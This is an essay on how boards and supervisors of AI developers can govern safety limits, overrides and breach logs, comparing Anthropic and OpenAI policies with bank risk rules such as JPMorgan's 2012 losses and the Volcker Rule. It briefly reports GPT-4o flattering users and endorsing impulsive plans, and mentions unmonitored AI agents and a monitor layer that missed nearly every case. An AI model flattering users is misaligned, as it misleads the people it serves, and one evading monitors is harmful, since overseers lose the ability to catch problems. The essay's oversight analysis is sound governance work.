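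Every step already had an approver, so requiring approval for overrides would have changed nothing. The problems were who approved each step and what they checked. Drew could raise a limit on the unit whose results she answered for. The Model Review Group was independent, but it approved a model that staff had barely tested against past results. The task force also found that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. Dimon and Hogan were independent enough, but they treated the excess as a temporary measurement problem.

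Holding the January limit would have cost the bank some money, because the portfolio was already large and hard to sell. But the portfolio was then a third of the size it reached by the end of March, and managers would have had to explain why it was growing. The case is stronger evidence against changing measures than Silicon Valley Bank's, because the new model contained a demonstrable error and the losses followed within weeks.

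JPMorgan later argued that it had not needed to disclose the new model earlier. According to a news report reposted by Better Markets as *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, chief financial officer Douglas Braunstein told the US securities regulator that the bank had reversed this "interim change" before it filed its quarterly report in May. On that view, a bank can change a measure, rely on it during a critical period and change it back without having to explain the change to investors at the time. An AI developer's board could prevent this by requiring notice when an override starts, even if the override ends before the next report is due.

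### Who may override at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two developers give their boards different powers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve it in advance only when marginal risk plays a major role.

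That approval is a real check, but its trigger is vague. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, and the two executives approve the report in which that question would arise. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Reading a rule narrowly can have the same effect as changing a measure, as when OpenAI interpreted its autonomy condition for GPT-5.3-Codex.

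The board may also learn of deployment decisions later than it used to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the two executives to share a deployment decision with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Version 3.4 requires them to share their decision after they approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months instead of with each model. Directors may well hear about releases sooner in practice, but the policy no longer requires it.

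At OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has more power to block a release than any body named in Anthropic's policy. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general obtained in 2025, the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds. It can therefore act on a danger that no limit covers, if someone informs it in time.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
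|---|---|---|
| Ordinary go-ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Relying on rivals' risks | Board and Trust must approve if this plays a major role | Ordinary route |
| Halting a model that meets the thresholds | No body named for this purpose | Safety and Security Committee |
| Changing the policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | Company; the committee sees material updates |

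### When a competitor lowers its standards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

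Those conditions are stricter than a bare appeal to marginal risk, and the public announcement is especially useful. But the only fixed floor is the competitor's standard. If the competitor's safeguards fail in 20% of serious attempts, a company that used to allow a 2% failure rate could allow 19% and still be the more protective of the two, provided it judged that attackers would gain little. The clause also has no expiry date, so the lower standard could outlast the release that justified it. OpenAI was planning to rewrite the framework in August 2026, and could easily add a date for restoring the original safeguards.

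Anthropic links its standards to competitors in the opposite direction. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises a similar delay until its own protections match theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

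These promises apply only in unusual circumstances, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether one applies. The first also ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and companies tend to overestimate how close their rivals are when a delay is expensive. The promises require no delay in the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and some have weak safeguards.

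### Smaller changes to Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's policy history contains milder versions of the other overrides. When Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished some tests three days late, it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed, poorer testing. That reason is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse alongside the change. Still, it doubled the limit when the delay called only for a three-day waiver.

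The same review found that staff had replaced the autonomy tests specified in the policy, although one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better. It then stopped specifying tests in the policy, partly because they changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. That may be unavoidable when a good test lasts only a few months, but it lets staff change a measure without asking the directors, as they could at JPMorgan.

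In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had lasting access to the model's weights or could request it. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would run under ASL-3. It argued that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of users, and that theft by a few employees hardly affected this danger. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic made the change for that reason or because the deadline had arrived and it could not meet the original standard.

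The most consequential change to how a limit is measured came in July 2026, when Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold for models that can automate AI research. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Under the revised wording, a model does not reach it this way if progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools and the tools only restore the old speed, because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has "proven difficult to operationalize".

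That explanation was given openly and may be right. But a model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold, and both the promised delays and the duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report apply only to highly capable models. This technical-looking definition therefore determines whether several of the policy's strongest commitments apply, so the board has good reason to examine it closely. Under the current policy, the board must approve such amendments.

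### The removal of the pause commitment

The largest override at an AI developer so far was Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the earlier version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not yet provide, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking some responses or using a weaker model to answer questions in a dangerous field. This provision resembled a well-designed waiver because it required a substitute for the missing protection.

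Anthropic promised that if interim measures were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training any model with comparable or greater abilities until it met the security standard. Version 3.0 dropped this sequence. In version 3.4, outside the competitor scenarios, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

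Besides the collective-action argument, Anthropic gave two other reasons in its announcement. The first was that its test results fell in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer show that the risk of biological misuse was low but could not show that it was high either. Even a lengthy laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A pause based on such evidence was unlikely to persuade governments or competitors to act. The second was that the company doubted it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited research by the think tank RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it preferred to change the policy openly rather than define its future standards so loosely that compliance would be easy.

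The employee who led the rewrite defended it in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published the same day. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The essay argues that the company could not build the required protections in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar. The earlier standard was achievable and had created urgency among staff, but they had begun to lose it when faced with an impossible one. A mistaken commitment can also draw people away from more useful safety work, or lead them to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. The essay asks readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is dishonourable.

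Critics replied that other people had already acted on the commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. An employee might have joined the company, or a legislator might have left a gap in a bill, because Anthropic had said that it would stop. If so, revising the promise harms them even if the new policy is better. The essay points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but concedes that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

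The two sides disagree most about the purpose of a voluntary commitment. If it is meant to focus a company's staff on a goal, as the essay argues, then an unreachable goal is a defect and the company should replace it. But if it is meant to stop executives from doing something they will later want to do, a commitment they can drop when it becomes burdensome never worked. The original policy did focus staff somewhat, and both Anthropic and the essay credit it with producing better filters against biological misuse. It never restrained executives, because the company changed it before they had to choose whether to comply with the higher thresholds.

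Anthropic rewrote the policy before it was in breach, which is much better than JPMorgan's approach. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating research. That threshold required only ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks of misaligned models, so reaching it would not by itself have forced a pause. The next threshold required security against theft by states, and the company could see that standard approaching.

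Advance notice would have reduced the harm to people who relied on the old rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect the day the company announced it, and the current policy still lets the company publish changes on the day they take effect. A board could require a 90-day wait before any loosening takes effect and hold models already in training to the old rule. The board could still correct errors, but it could no longer loosen the standard for a model after seeing its test results.

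### GPT-4o and the missing limit

Sometimes a company dismisses a warning without overriding a limit, because it has not set one. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the favourable results despite the testers' vague concern, and later called this the wrong decision.

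OpenAI's framework covers severe harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, so the update breached none of its thresholds. A bank-style procedure would not have escalated the update or required anyone to sign an override. OpenAI later said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

A developer could let any designated tester file a written objection, which a named executive must answer before the release. Treating every tester's unease as a veto instead would stop most releases. Under the objection rule, the executive could still have approved GPT-4o, but would have had to explain why the testers were wrong, and might have asked for another week of testing.

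### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic was still willing to delay a model voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic "undertook it proactively". Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

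The company announced two other restrictions. It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

These overrides in the stricter direction support the claim that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. They are weaker evidence about what it would do under pressure, because Anthropic chose the timing and length itself. In the passage announcing the training delay, Amodei gave goals but no measurable standard that the company must meet before training starts, so outsiders will not be able to tell in January whether Anthropic reached its higher standard or the time ran out.

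The delay also doesn't seem to have put investors off. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of the cost of losing customers over several months, and Anthropic could go on selling its existing models. But the reaction weakens the assumption that shareholders will always punish a pause.

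In the essay that contained the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive still described a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei also wants the law to block models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Anthropic removed a similar rule from its own policy in February. Removing the rule while supporting such a law is consistent if one accepts the collective-action argument, since a law would bind competitors too. Until such a law exists, however, the people who would bear the commercial cost of a pause still decide whether to pause.

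### Conditions for a valid override

Sharma, who advises on AI standards, proposes that every override name the person who made the decision and record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". Both requirements are easy to meet, but JPMorgan's case suggests that they need strengthening, since its approvers were known and had reasons. The approver should not run the unit that wants the exception or receive a bonus that depends on it. When a measure is changed, the reasons should include the result under the old method, and someone outside the unit should have checked the new method.

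An expiry date limits the damage if the reasons for a waiver turn out to be wrong. In the worked example, running the model for a whole year after the failed test could plausibly add about 1 in 4,500 to the biological risk that the limit permits, while a three-week waiver would add only about 1 in 79,000. But seventeen consecutive waivers would cover almost the whole year, so each renewal should go to a more senior body than the last. When a waiver expires, the company should also return to the old limit, measured the old way. JPMorgan's temporary limit increase was due to end on 31 January, but by then its new risk model had made the old limit easy to meet.

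The company must also be able to afford to say no to a launch. Sharma suggests that before approving one, the board ask the chief financial officer to model which computing bills would continue during a 90-day delay, what customers would be owed, and how cash, financial forecasts and pay would be affected. The 90 days are a stress test, not a recommended length.

A hypothetical developer shows what such a test can reveal. Each quarter it takes in $6 billion from its existing models and spends $8 billion, and it expects to break even by launching a new model that brings in another $2 billion. A 90-day delay would cost it that $2 billion, which it could cover from its $4 billion of cash. But it has also promised customers the new model by a fixed date and would owe them $1.5 billion in refunds, leaving it with $0.5 billion. The board has the formal power to order the delay, but if lenders require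 the company to hold at least $1 billion in cash, using that power would put it in default.

Before a launch, the board can reduce the financial pressure to override a limit by keeping more cash, leaving release dates out of contracts, or negotiating looser terms with lenders. It should also review executive pay, because executives who would lose a bonus over a missed release date have a personal reason to ask for an override. The Financial Stability Board wants banks to link their risk appetite statements to their financial plans and compensation programmes for similar reasons.

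Anthropic probably has less trouble with cash than the invented company, at least for now. Its listing in November raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay. In a long pause, it would mainly lose ground to competitors, and a financial reserve cannot prevent that. The 90-day test is therefore necessary but covers only part of the pressure on a board.

Finally, somebody has to be able to act when managers ignore the procedure. Sharma wants prompt escalation to the board committee, a plan to correct the problem, and clear consequences for unauthorised overrides. At Anthropic, outside shareholders could do little to enforce the Trust's role. To sue under the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Nobody who first bought shares at the listing can qualify before November 2027. Until then,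 if executives relied heavily on marginal risk without seeking the required approval, enforcing the agreement would be mainly up to the trustees, the company and the founders' holding company.

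## Recording breaches and overrides, and reading the pattern

A director who joins the board a year after the company raised a limit or changed a measure cannot tell from current risk reports that the company used to be stricter. A permanent log of breaches and overrides preserves this history. Once the log covers a year or so, directors can also look for habits that no single decision reveals.

### The Volcker Rule's limit records

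American banks already have to keep similar records for their trading limits. The Volcker Rule, which followed the 2008 crisis, forbids banks to speculate for their own profit but lets them hold securities to serve customers. A trading desk that does this must keep its positions in line with what customers are likely to want in the near term. That standard is vague, so the rule offers a simpler test. Under eCFR's *Permitted underwriting and market making-related activities*, the OCC, which supervises national banks, presumes that a desk complies if the bank sets and enforces suitable internal limits for it.

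In return, the bank must record every limit that the desk exceeds and every temporary or permanent increase in a limit, and show these records to the OCC on request. After a breach or an increase, the bank keeps the presumption only if it acts as promptly as possible to bring the desk back into compliance and follows written procedures. Someone must review and approve any trade that exceeds a limit. An increase requires a "demonstrable analysis" of the reasons for it, and an independent person must review both the analysis and the approval.

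The bank must record a limit increase even if no breach came before it. Otherwise, a manager who expects to exceed a limit next week could raise it today and leave the log empty. The rule does not mention changes to how a bank measures risk, such as the new model that helped bring JPMorgan back within its limit in 2012. An AI developer's log should include those changes too.

Regulators adopted these requirements in 2019, and banks had to comply from January 2021, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2019-56* (2019). The legal publisher CCH (2019) noted that regulators chose to have banks provide records on request instead of promptly reporting each limit breach or increase. This saves paperwork, but a supervisor that does not request the records will not see a worrying pattern. The rule does not require banks to publish the records either, so outsiders cannot compare breach rates. An AI developer's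 board can avoid missing such patterns by having the whole log sent to its risk committee every quarter.

### BCBS 239 and the quality of risk data

A log also needs accurate figures, which large banks have found hard to produce. During the 2008 crisis, many could not add up their exposures fully, quickly and accurately. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239.

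Eleven of the fourteen principles apply to banks and three to supervisors. A bank needs sound governance and computer systems for its risk data. It must be able to combine data from all its units accurately, completely and on time, and adapt the data to new questions. Its reports must be accurate, comprehensive, clear and frequent enough, and must reach the people who need them.

The Basel Committee gave the largest banks three years to comply with its risk data principles. Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, found that banks still had not fully complied ten years after that deadline. Three global banks complied fully at the end of 2017, according to *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation*, but the next assessment found none that did. The latest published ratings, in the committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for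 effective risk data aggregation* (2023), show that in June 2022 two of 31 banks complied fully and no principle was fully in place at every bank. Progress had stalled or reversed on six of the eleven principles, according to Forvis Mazars (2024).

The count of fully compliant banks makes the results look worse than they were. Supervisors rated each bank from 1 to 4 on each principle, and a 3 meant only minor work remained. PwC's *BCBS 239 Progress Report* put the average at 3.17 in 2022, up from 3.14 in 2019. Most banks were therefore fairly close to the standard but had barely improved since 2019. The Basel Committee blamed fragmented and outdated computer systems, manual work, underfunded programmes and too little attention from boards.

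It also warned that some of the lower ratings might reflect closer inspection. Supervisors in some countries had begun to examine banks more intrusively, and the pandemic had exposed previously unnoticed weaknesses. Closer inspection can also increase the number of breaches in a company's log.

The Basel Committee's January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), identifies two continuing problems, though it gives no new ratings. Banks still have trouble tracing figures back to their origin (data lineage) and producing accurate reports at short notice, especially in a crisis. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) also announced a renewed focus on long-standing deficiencies in banks' risk reporting.

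An AI developer has an easier task than a global bank, since its log may hold only a few dozen entries a year and it has fewer old systems to connect. But lineage matters just as much. If the log records one safeguard failure in 150 attempts, an auditor should be able to find all 150 transcripts and the exact versions of the model and filter used. Developers change both often, so they need to save the old versions to be able to repeat the test. The newsletter suggests that banks practise producing unplanned reports in good times. A developer's board could do the same by asking, on an ordinary day, for every breach in the past year that involved a particular filter, and timing the response.

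### What each entry should contain

The Volcker Rule lets the OCC decide what form the records take. An AI developer can draw on the escalation procedure and the failures at banks to decide what its records should contain. The sample below records the failed test from the worked example, which the company graded as a serious breach.

| Item | Sample entry | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and version | Biological safeguards may fail in at most 2% of serious attempts; version 3, which assumes two attempts a year and a 1% chance that an unimpeded one succeeds | Shows whether the limit or its assumptions changed later |
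| Reading and uncertainty | 1 failure in 150 attempts; upper bound 3.1% | The observed rate of 0.7% alone would look safe |
| Start and discovery | Filter updated 24 February; outside testers found the failure on 3 March at 10:00 | Shows how long the breach went unnoticed, and who noticed it |
| Notifications | Chief risk officer 10:40; chief executive and committee chair 16:00 | Lets an auditor check each deadline |
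| What stopped | Detailed biology help for unvetted users, from 12:30; everything else continued | Shows how much risk remained during the inquiry |
| Decision and reasons | Chief risk officer, 5 March: keep the restriction until a new filter passes; committee agreed on 9 March | Names someone who can answer for the decision |
| Dissent | Head of product: the restriction is too broad and blocks students | Preserves warnings and objections for later comparison with events |
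| Expiry of any waiver | No waiver | Prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent |
| Cure and verification | New filter on 14 March; 300 new attempts without a failure; checked by risk staff who did not build it | Separates a repair that someone has tested from a promise |

Staff should open a log entry at the first alert, before anyone knows whether it is genuine. If the alert proves false, they record why and leave the entry in place. Without this rule, a manager could keep a real breach out of the log by calling it a measurement error. For an override, the reasons must be in the log before the release, as Sharma proposes. A raised limit or changed measure needs its own entry, even if there was no breach.

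The dissent line is easy to neglect because an entry looks complete without it, but its main value comes later. If a tester objected to three waivers in a year and problems followed two of them, the board has good reason to listen to that tester's fourth objection. An entry with no dissent should list the people the decision-maker asked, so that readers can tell who agreed and who wasn't asked.

### Anthropic's published lapses

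The self-review Anthropic published in October 2024 resembles a very short log. It lists two lapses besides the late tests and the replaced autonomy tests. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step, so they may have understated its abilities. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

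Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to three of them partly by changing the policy's text, and to the fourth by tracking the gaps in its tests. Each change may have been sensible, and few companies volunteer such a list. But the list omits who discovered each lapse, when they discovered it and who approved the response, so outsiders cannot check whether the company reacted quickly or whether anyone disagreed.

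Anthropic's current policy requires more record-keeping. The company promises to document every staff report of possible noncompliance, along with its own findings. Its quarterly updates to the board must cover even unsubstantiated reports, and it will tell the board promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. It also tracks noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports and generally discloses them in a later report.

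About once a year, an outside reviewer is to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover outcomes. With a full log, the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved an exception and when, but the directors would still have to judge whether the exception was wise.

### A year of ten breaches

The log below belongs to another invented developer, whose escalation rules are looser than those in the worked example. This developer released new models on 12 May and 20 October. "Own team" means the team whose work caused the breach also found it.

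| No. | Found | Limit on | Found by | Days to board | Closed | How it was closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 January | Biology filter failures | Outside testers | 2 | 6 February | Stronger filter |
| 2 | 9 February | Staff access to model weights | Internal audit | 5 | 27 February | Tighter access controls |
| 3 | 20 March | Hacking filter failures | Own team | 10 | 25 March | 30-day waiver |
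| 4 | 28 April | Hacking filter failures | Risk staff | 8 | 6 May | Limit raised from 2% to 3% |
| 5 | 4 May | Overdue safety tests | Own team | 12 | 9 May | Longer interval allowed |
| 6 | 17 June | Time to shut down all copies | Risk staff | 3 | 8 July | Faster shutdown system |
| 7 | 2 September | Unmonitored AI agents | Automated monitor | 19 | 9 September | 30-day waiver |
| 8 | 1 October | Hacking filter failures | Own team | 24 | 14 October | Limit raised from 3% to 5% |
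| 9 | 8 October | Biology filter failures | Outside testers | 30 | 16 October | Measure changed |
| 10 | 13 October | Unmonitored AI agents | Own team | 41 | 17 October | Limit raised |

Of the ten breaches, the company closed three by strengthening safeguards, waived two, loosened the limit for four, and changed the measure for one. It therefore closed seven without reducing risk.

This percentage may mean that managers treat limits as negotiable. The hacking filter is the clearest case, because the company waived its limit once, then raised it twice, from 2% to 5%, and never repaired the filter. But a young company sets its first limits with little evidence, so some will be too strict and need raising. The percentage also counts every breach equally, regardless of how much risk each one added. If the three cured breaches had added 9 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and the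 other seven only 1 in 10,000 together, the company would have removed 90% of the added risk.

A director can partly test the innocent explanation by asking how many limits the company tightened that year. Honest errors in first estimates should make some limits too loose and others too strict. If the company loosened several limits and tightened none, it is probably correcting only the errors that restrict it. The company should also justify each loosened limit with something besides the breach itself, such as a new study. Anthropic similarly says it will strive not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it failed to achieve them.

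The next measure is the delay in telling the board. The ten delays, in order, were 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 19, 24, 30 and 41 days, with a median of 11. The median was 3 days for the three breaches that the company cured and 19 days for the other seven.

The gap could mean that managers delayed reporting breaches until they had settled the matter in their own favour. Staff may instead have reported the most dangerous breaches first, which were also the ones most worth repairing. Each breach's recorded grade would help decide between these explanations. If breaches 8 to 10 had the same grade as breach 1, their seriousness does not explain the delay.

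The teams that caused the breaches found four of the ten, or 40%. A high share can be a good sign, since people who fear punishment rarely report their own mistakes, but it can also mean that nobody else is looking for breaches. A low share might mean that teams are afraid to report, or that excellent outside testers find the breaches first. Of the four self-reported breaches in this log, one ended in a waiver, three in a looser limit, and none in a repair. Teams may have learned to report a breach together with a request to relax the rule, or they may know better than anyone which limits make no sense. The committee could find out which by having independent staff examine those four requests.

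Four of the ten breaches (numbers 4, 8, 9 and 10) were of limits the company had already breached that year, a repeat rate of 40%. Three of these followed an override. The other, of the biology filter limit, came eight months after a repair. The repair may have been poor, or attackers may have found a new method that no filter built in February could have stopped.

The repeat rate is flawed because it makes careless companies look better. After the company raised the hacking limit to 3%, a reading of 2.5% no longer counted as a breach, so it could not count as a repeat. Staff should therefore also compare each reading with the limits and methods in force at the start of the year.

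### Comparing closures with launch dates

The dates in the log are more worrying than any of the ratios. The company closed five breaches in the week before a launch, two in May and three in October, each time by loosening the limit or changing the measure. The board learned of four of them only after the model was on sale. Of the five other breaches the company closed during the rest of the year, it cured three.

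Companies test most heavily just before a release, so they should expect to find more breaches then. That explains why the breaches cluster before launches, but not why none of those breaches was closed by a repair. However, there are only ten closures, and if the five before a launch were picked from them at random, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that none was a repair. The pattern justifies questions to management but does not prove that managers bent the limits to meet a release date. Two or three more years of the same pattern would make the evidence much stronger, as would messages that give the launch as a reason.

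When a log is small, directors can often learn more by reading every entry than by calculating percentages. Percentages become more useful when there are hundreds of breaches, as at JPMorgan in 2012, too many for any director to follow individually. Even then, the committee should read a random sample of entries in full, because percentages cannot show whether the stated reasons are good.

### Few breaches and many breaches

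An empty log is the hardest to interpret. The company may be safe, its limits may be so loose that nothing exceeds them, or its staff may be failing to detect breaches.

A board can judge whether limits are loose by looking at how close the readings come to them. If a limit allows a filter to fail in 20% of attempts and the filter never fails in more than 1%, the limit isn't constraining anyone. A large margin can also reflect good engineering, but then the company could easily lower the limit. If managers were reluctant to lower it, that would suggest they expect to need the margin.

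The number of breaches staff find depends on how often they check. Suppose a safeguard is below standard 10% of the time, and each check reliably shows its condition that day. With four independent checks a year, the chance of finding no problem is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With weekly checks, it falls to 0.4%. A log should therefore record the number of checks as well as the number of breaches, because a company could otherwise halve its recorded breaches by checking half as often.

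The company can also plant failures to see whether staff notice them. If risk staff secretly introduce twenty harmless faults and the normal process finds twelve, it detects about 60% of such faults, so ten recorded breaches would suggest about seventeen real ones. This estimate is rough because real breaches may be better hidden than planted ones. OpenAI's tests of its monitor with GPT-6 Astra were similar. The first layer missed nearly every case, so an empty log from that layer alone would have been almost no evidence of safety.

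Frequent breaches can be a sign of good risk management. A company with strict limits, thorough tests and staff who report honestly will record more breaches than a careless competitor, so the number of breaches is a poor basis for ranking companies. This explanation is a weaker defence if the same breaches keep recurring or the company keeps loosening its limits, since honest reporting does little good unless someone acts on it.

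### Gaming the log

Managers who know that directors watch these ratios have a motive to improve the figures without reducing the risk. They could record ten related failures as one breach, grade a breach as a warning, or start timing a breach only after a long investigation. They could also make a token change to a filter so that a breach counts as cured.

In an append-only log, staff can add entries but cannot edit or delete them, so they must correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. To make secret changes detectable, a computer can calculate a short code from each entry and include it in the next, so that changing an old entry would change every later code. If the company sends the latest code to its outside auditor each day, even an administrator with full access could not change earlier entries unnoticed. These safeguards do not detect breaches that nobody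 records.

Recording breaches independently of the team responsible reduces that problem. The testing system can automatically open an entry when a result exceeds a limit, using the time of the test. Outside testers, monitoring staff and internal auditors should be able to write in the log directly. The responsible team can add comments but should not control the description or the grade. Internal auditors could look for missing entries by comparing the log with raw test results, repair requests and user complaints.

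Pay can undo these protections. The Financial Stability Board wants pay to reward staying within the risk appetite, but if a manager's bonus falls with every recorded breach, the manager has a reason to record fewer. A better rule would penalise late or missing entries and repeated failures to fix problems, but not honest mistakes that are promptly reported. People who knowingly exceed a limit still need to face consequences, because otherwise staff have little reason to stay within it.

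### Records and candour

A detailed log may also make people less frank. An engineer who writes "I think this filter is unsafe" may worry about how the sentence will look to an executive, a journalist or a court. Staff might then raise doubts only in conversation, and the log would be fully filled in but useless. This is a real risk, especially for the dissent line, but at a company without records, an engineer who gave a warning cannot later show that anyone heard it.

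The company can lower the personal risk of recording breaches and overrides. Entries should describe events and decisions, and leave individual fault to a separate process. Staff should be able to record dissent without giving their names to management. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers staff more than one recipient, and promises to protect them from retaliation. In 2026, it also added a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. That should help people who are unsure whether they have seen a breach, but a company needs to make sure that real breaches are still recorded after an informal answer.

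Sensitive details, such as the trick that defeated a biology filter, can go in a restricted attachment. The rest of the entry can then circulate among staff, who are well placed to notice what is missing from it. The company might publish yearly totals, including the number of tests and how breaches were closed, and release fuller entries after a delay. Outsiders could not judge a particular decision from the totals, but they could see, for example, that a company had closed seven of ten breaches without reducing the risk, and ask why.

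## What supervisors of AI developers can see and do

Directors can learn of breaches from an internal log, but the log doesn't protect the public if they ignore it. Bank supervisors address this by reading the records themselves. Several public authorities now have some power over AI developers, but most learn about harm after it has happened and hear little about the limits the company exceeded beforehand.

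### How examiners use a bank's records

The Financial Stability Board tells supervisors to regularly discuss with each bank any limit breaches, changes to its risk appetite framework, and large departures from the board's statement. Besides checking the minutes for signs that the board approves proposals without scrutiny, supervisors can read planning documents and board reports, and ask directors how the risk appetite affected the bank's decisions. A director who cannot name one loan or business that the bank turned down has probably never used the statement.

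At the largest American banks, the OCC and the Federal Reserve assign teams of examiners who follow one bank all year, often from desks in the bank's building. They receive many of the same risk reports as the bank's managers and can ask for the documents behind them. If a trading desk's limit rises two days after the desk exceeded it, an examiner can ask for the approval memo the same day and talk to the person who signed it. When examiners find a serious weakness, they write to the bank's management and board, who must fix it. Nearly all of this stays confidential, so the bank can hand over frank documents without showing them to its competitors.

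Examiners can still fail to follow up on a limit breach that a firm has reported to them. In early 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. According to the Senate's investigators, the bank reported to the OCC that its Chief Investment Office had exceeded its risk limit in January and that a new model would lower the office's measured risk. The examiners did not follow up until newspapers wrote about the London Whale in April.

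### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, and its powers over frontier developers are probably stronger than any other authority's.

Under the act, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance, and it sets a deadline in each request. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model, ask for the source code and appoint outside experts. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding information or supplying false information.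 For the hypothetical developer that takes in $6 billion a quarter, 3% is $720 million.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and every update without being asked, within five business days and with an explanation of what changed and why. Around the time of a model's release, they also send a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The code also requires signatories to assign oversight of these risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body.

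A signatory has between two and fifteen days to send its first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model played a part in the incident, so a company with poor monitoring finds out later and can report later.

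Two parts of the code come closest to a breach log. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its own framework and list each time it did not, with the reasons. It must also keep track of its key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, so it can show them to the AI Office on request.

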